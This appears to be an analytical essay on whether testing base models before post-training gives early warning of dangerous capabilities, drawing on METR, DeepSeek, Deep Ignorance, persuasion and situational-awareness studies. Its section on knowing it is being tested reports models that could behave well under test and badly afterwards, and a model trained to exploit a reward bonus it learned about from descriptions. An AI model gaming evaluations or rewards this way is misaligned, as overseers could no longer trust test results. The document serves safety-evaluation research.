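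A multiple is a poor way to compare margins at these levels, since a model that starts at 40% can't improve sixfold. Odds have no such ceiling. If post-training multiplies the odds of success by m, a base model will reach 20% after training when its score a satisfies

a / (1 − a) = 0.25 / m,

where 0.25 is the odds that correspond to 20%. The table applies this to pairs of scores from METR, from Guo and colleagues, and from the Tencent team's experiments with base models as agents:

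| Base model and test | Base | After post-training | Odds multiplied by | Where the alarm should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, METR's agent tasks | 5% | 30% | 8.1 | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, tuned as V3, AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 39.2% | 3.5 | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, tuned as R1-Zero, AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% | 19 | 1.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5, SWE-bench Verified | 37.7% | 74.0% | 4.7 | 5.0% |
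| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 34.2% | 69.2% | 4.3 | 5.5% |

These figures are rough and come from very different tests. Borrowed steps contributed to both software scores for base models, and the tuned Qwen score comes from a public report with a different set-up. DeepSeek-V3-Base was tested on AIME in a question-and-answer format with no solved examples, so its 15.6% score may understate its ability.

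The two DeepSeek rows matter most because both models start from the same base model and so from the same score. A company that had set its margin from V3 would have put the alarm at 6.7%, about five times too high for R1-Zero. It would have made this error even though it tested the base model correctly, because a new training method had made the old margin obsolete.

The right margin also varies by skill. R1-Zero did far better than V3 at competition mathematics, but only slightly better on SWE-bench Verified (43.2% against 42.0%) and much worse on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing (12.2% against 49.6%). Guo and colleagues explain that they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take too long to run. An evaluator therefore needs to know both the base model's scores and what the developer plans to train on.

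An alarm set at 1.3%, the lowest level in the table, would be the safest but is hard to use. A tester would need about 230 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower, assuming that every attempt had the same chance. The choice of scaffold matters more here than the exact threshold. On software tasks, all six base models in the Tencent team's experiments would set off the alarm, since even the weakest solved 4%. In NVIDIA's scaffold, five base models solved nothing and would not set it off, although their tuned versions are capable agents.

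### Knowledge of biological threats

School mathematics and software repair are only proxies for the abilities that worry evaluators. The case for using base-model tests as a warning is stronger for some hazards than for others, and probably strongest for hazardous knowledge, which testers can measure with multiple-choice questions that don't require the model to act or hold a conversation.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing a subject from the pretraining data keeps a model ignorant of it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a final stage of training. They skipped instruction tuning because the models only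 had to answer single questions.

The questions came from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Each question has four options, and always choosing the longest gives a score of 46%. The researchers trained their unfiltered model until it reached 50%, barely above that score. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each option separately, without showing the model the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

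To test whether the filtered models would stay ignorant, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to the threat. The models' scores stayed low through 10,000 steps. The team also applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, to models that had already learned the material. These models also scored low at first, but fine-tuning them on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to bring the knowledge back.

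This evidence is a good reason to test the base model. A finished model can score low because it never learned the material or because its knowledge was suppressed, but only in the first case would its base model have scored low too. The evidence also suggests that a negative result on a well-made knowledge test will still hold after a moderate amount of later training, though a developer could presumably teach the model what it had missed by training it on billions of tokens of biology.

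A base model that fails a closed-book test could still become an agent that finds papers and uses them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. The researchers point out that a person with the same search engine could read the papers too, so such an agent might add little. This argument is less convincing if the agent can combine many papers that the person wouldn't understand.

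Base-model tests can also give false alarms. In another experiment, the team trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, hoping to reduce their knowledge further. The models' scores often went up instead. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit hints in the questions. A base model that does well on such a test may therefore know less than its score suggests.

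### Persuasion

Post-training matters much more for persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. People rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation, which lasted two to ten turns. The researchers measured the effect in percentage points, compared with people who had no such conversation.

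Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points across all the models, and 1.83 points among open models that had all received the same chat training. Some of the ability therefore evidently comes from pretraining.

The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as differing only in their post-training, were 3.50 points apart when compared directly. On the overall trend, the same gain would require about 160 times as much pretraining compute. A warning system calibrated on the August version would have been badly out of date by March.

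Outsiders can do something similar with a small model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. Llama-3.1-8B then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model selected one. This raised Llama's effect on opinion from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, without changing Llama's weights.

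The study included no raw base model. The versions the paper labels "Base" had already been through chat training if they were open, or their developer's full post-training if they were closed. A tester could ask a base model to write a persuasive message, but that would miss part of the danger, because GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message. A base-model test might therefore rank models by their underlying ability, but it would be a poor guide to how persuasive the finished product will be.

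### Knowing that it is being tested

Evaluators also worry about situational awareness, meaning that a model knows what it is and can tell whether someone is testing it. A model with bad aims could use this to behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, wanted early warning of situational awareness, so they looked for a simpler skill that it would require. That skill is using facts from training that the prompt doesn't mention.

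Researchers invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned base models on descriptions of them, such as "The Pangolin AI answers in German". The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. They then prompted the model to answer an English question as Pangolin and counted a reply in German as correct. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 2% before fine-tuning and at most 6% after training on each description repeated many times in the same words. With 300 paraphrases of each description in the training data, it scored 17%. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

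Berglund and colleagues concluded that base models of the time had very weak situational awareness at best. They could not say whether pretraining or later training would matter more in future, but they thought ChatGPT with GPT-4 already seemed much more aware than base models.

One of their experiments suggests that a low base-model score might not be reassuring, because a model that seldom acts on something it knows can start doing so regularly once training rewards it. They gave LLaMA-7B the chatbot descriptions and then trained it with reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin. A cheerful review earned up to 1 point, and any reply in German earned 10. After 500 steps, the model was writing in German 88% of the time. A copy that had never read about Pangolin did not discover the bonus.

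Reinforcement learning has since increased evaluation awareness in a much more realistic setting, a training run that OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025. A tester who looked only at the start of that run would have missed most of that awareness. The skill that Berglund and colleagues tested may still be worth tracking in base models, since it shows whether they can connect information about tests from their training data with the current prompt. But a base model that writes "this is probably an evaluation" may only be continuing a text in which someone would say that.

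### Long tasks and hacking

Base-model tests give the weakest warning of dangers that depend on a model completing a whole task. Anthropic's 24-hour protein-design trial and the UK AI Security Institute's exercises on simulated networks both test this ability. Base models often fail to follow up on a failed test or submit finished work, so their scores on whole tasks will mostly reflect those weaknesses.

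Testers can instead look for the separate skills that the job requires. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a sample policy for companies whose models are not yet among the most advanced, explains that if a model robustly can't do a task that is a prerequisite for a dangerous capability, the model very likely lacks that capability. For hacking, the policy suggests starting with a cheap benchmark such as eyeballvul, which tests whether models can find security flaws in code.

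The word "robustly" in METR's standard for ruling out a capability requires testers to make the kind of effort that a malicious person with the full weights might make. This could include fine-tuning the model to attempt harmful tasks, giving it the best tools and scaffold, and running several agents together. After those changes, they are no longer testing a base model, so a raw base model's failure can't meet the standard, however many attempts it gets.

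A success is still informative. If a base model can find serious flaws in code it has not seen before, it already has much of what an attacker needs. Post-training may or may not turn the model into an agent that can carry out an attack, but the developer has good reason to find out under secure conditions.

### What testing early gains

The sample policy starts with tests that are easy to run, for a similar reason. A company first uses ordinary benchmarks of general ability and a few on hazards, such as multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. It sets its thresholds well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. If a model reaches any threshold, stricter rules take effect and the company runs full evaluations. The company also uses results from successive models to forecast how much more training compute would take a model past a threshold, and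 shares those forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months.

Many of these first tests would suit base models, though METR doesn't single them out. A false alarm only leads to a fuller test that wasn't needed, so the company can set a low threshold. A missed warning is more dangerous, because under this scheme the company may then skip the fuller test. For agent benchmarks, METR recommends training the model to use tools, so a base model would need post-training first.

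The company gains more time by testing earlier. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 processors for about 54 days, so testing a checkpoint saved halfway would have given its staff nearly four weeks' notice before pretraining finished. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took a little over eight days on a quarter as many processors. V3's own post-training used 5,000 GPU-hours, which would have occupied the whole cluster for about two and a half hours. Preparing data and checking results takes far longer than that, but a company that waits for the finished base model has already lost most of the possible notice.

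The notice still helps if the company needs to improve its security. Under METR's policy, a company that begins a full evaluation has four weeks to confirm that its security matches the model's capabilities. If it can't, it must stop developing more capable models until it can. It is better to find inadequate security before the dangerous agent exists, because there is then less for a thief to steal or for staff to misuse.

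R1-Zero also shows a weakness in the policy's timetable. METR calls for a new full evaluation when a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months to catch improvements in post-training. R1-Zero's training added only about 4% to the GPU-hours used for its base model, and the paper on it appeared a month after V3. Neither rule would have required a new evaluation in time, unless the company had counted the better training method as a large increase in effective compute. Repeating the base-model test wouldn't have helped either, because the base model hadn't changed. To catch the improvement in time, the company would have had to retest whenever it adopted a new kind of post-training.

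This matters most for a company that plans to publish a base model, because it can't withdraw the weights if someone later finds a better way to train them. DeepSeek estimates that R1-Zero's training would cost about $202,000 in rented computing time, compared with more than $5 million for pretraining. Once the base model was public, any group with about $202,000 and enough skill could attempt that further training. The publisher therefore needs a safety margin that covers training methods it has not yet tried.
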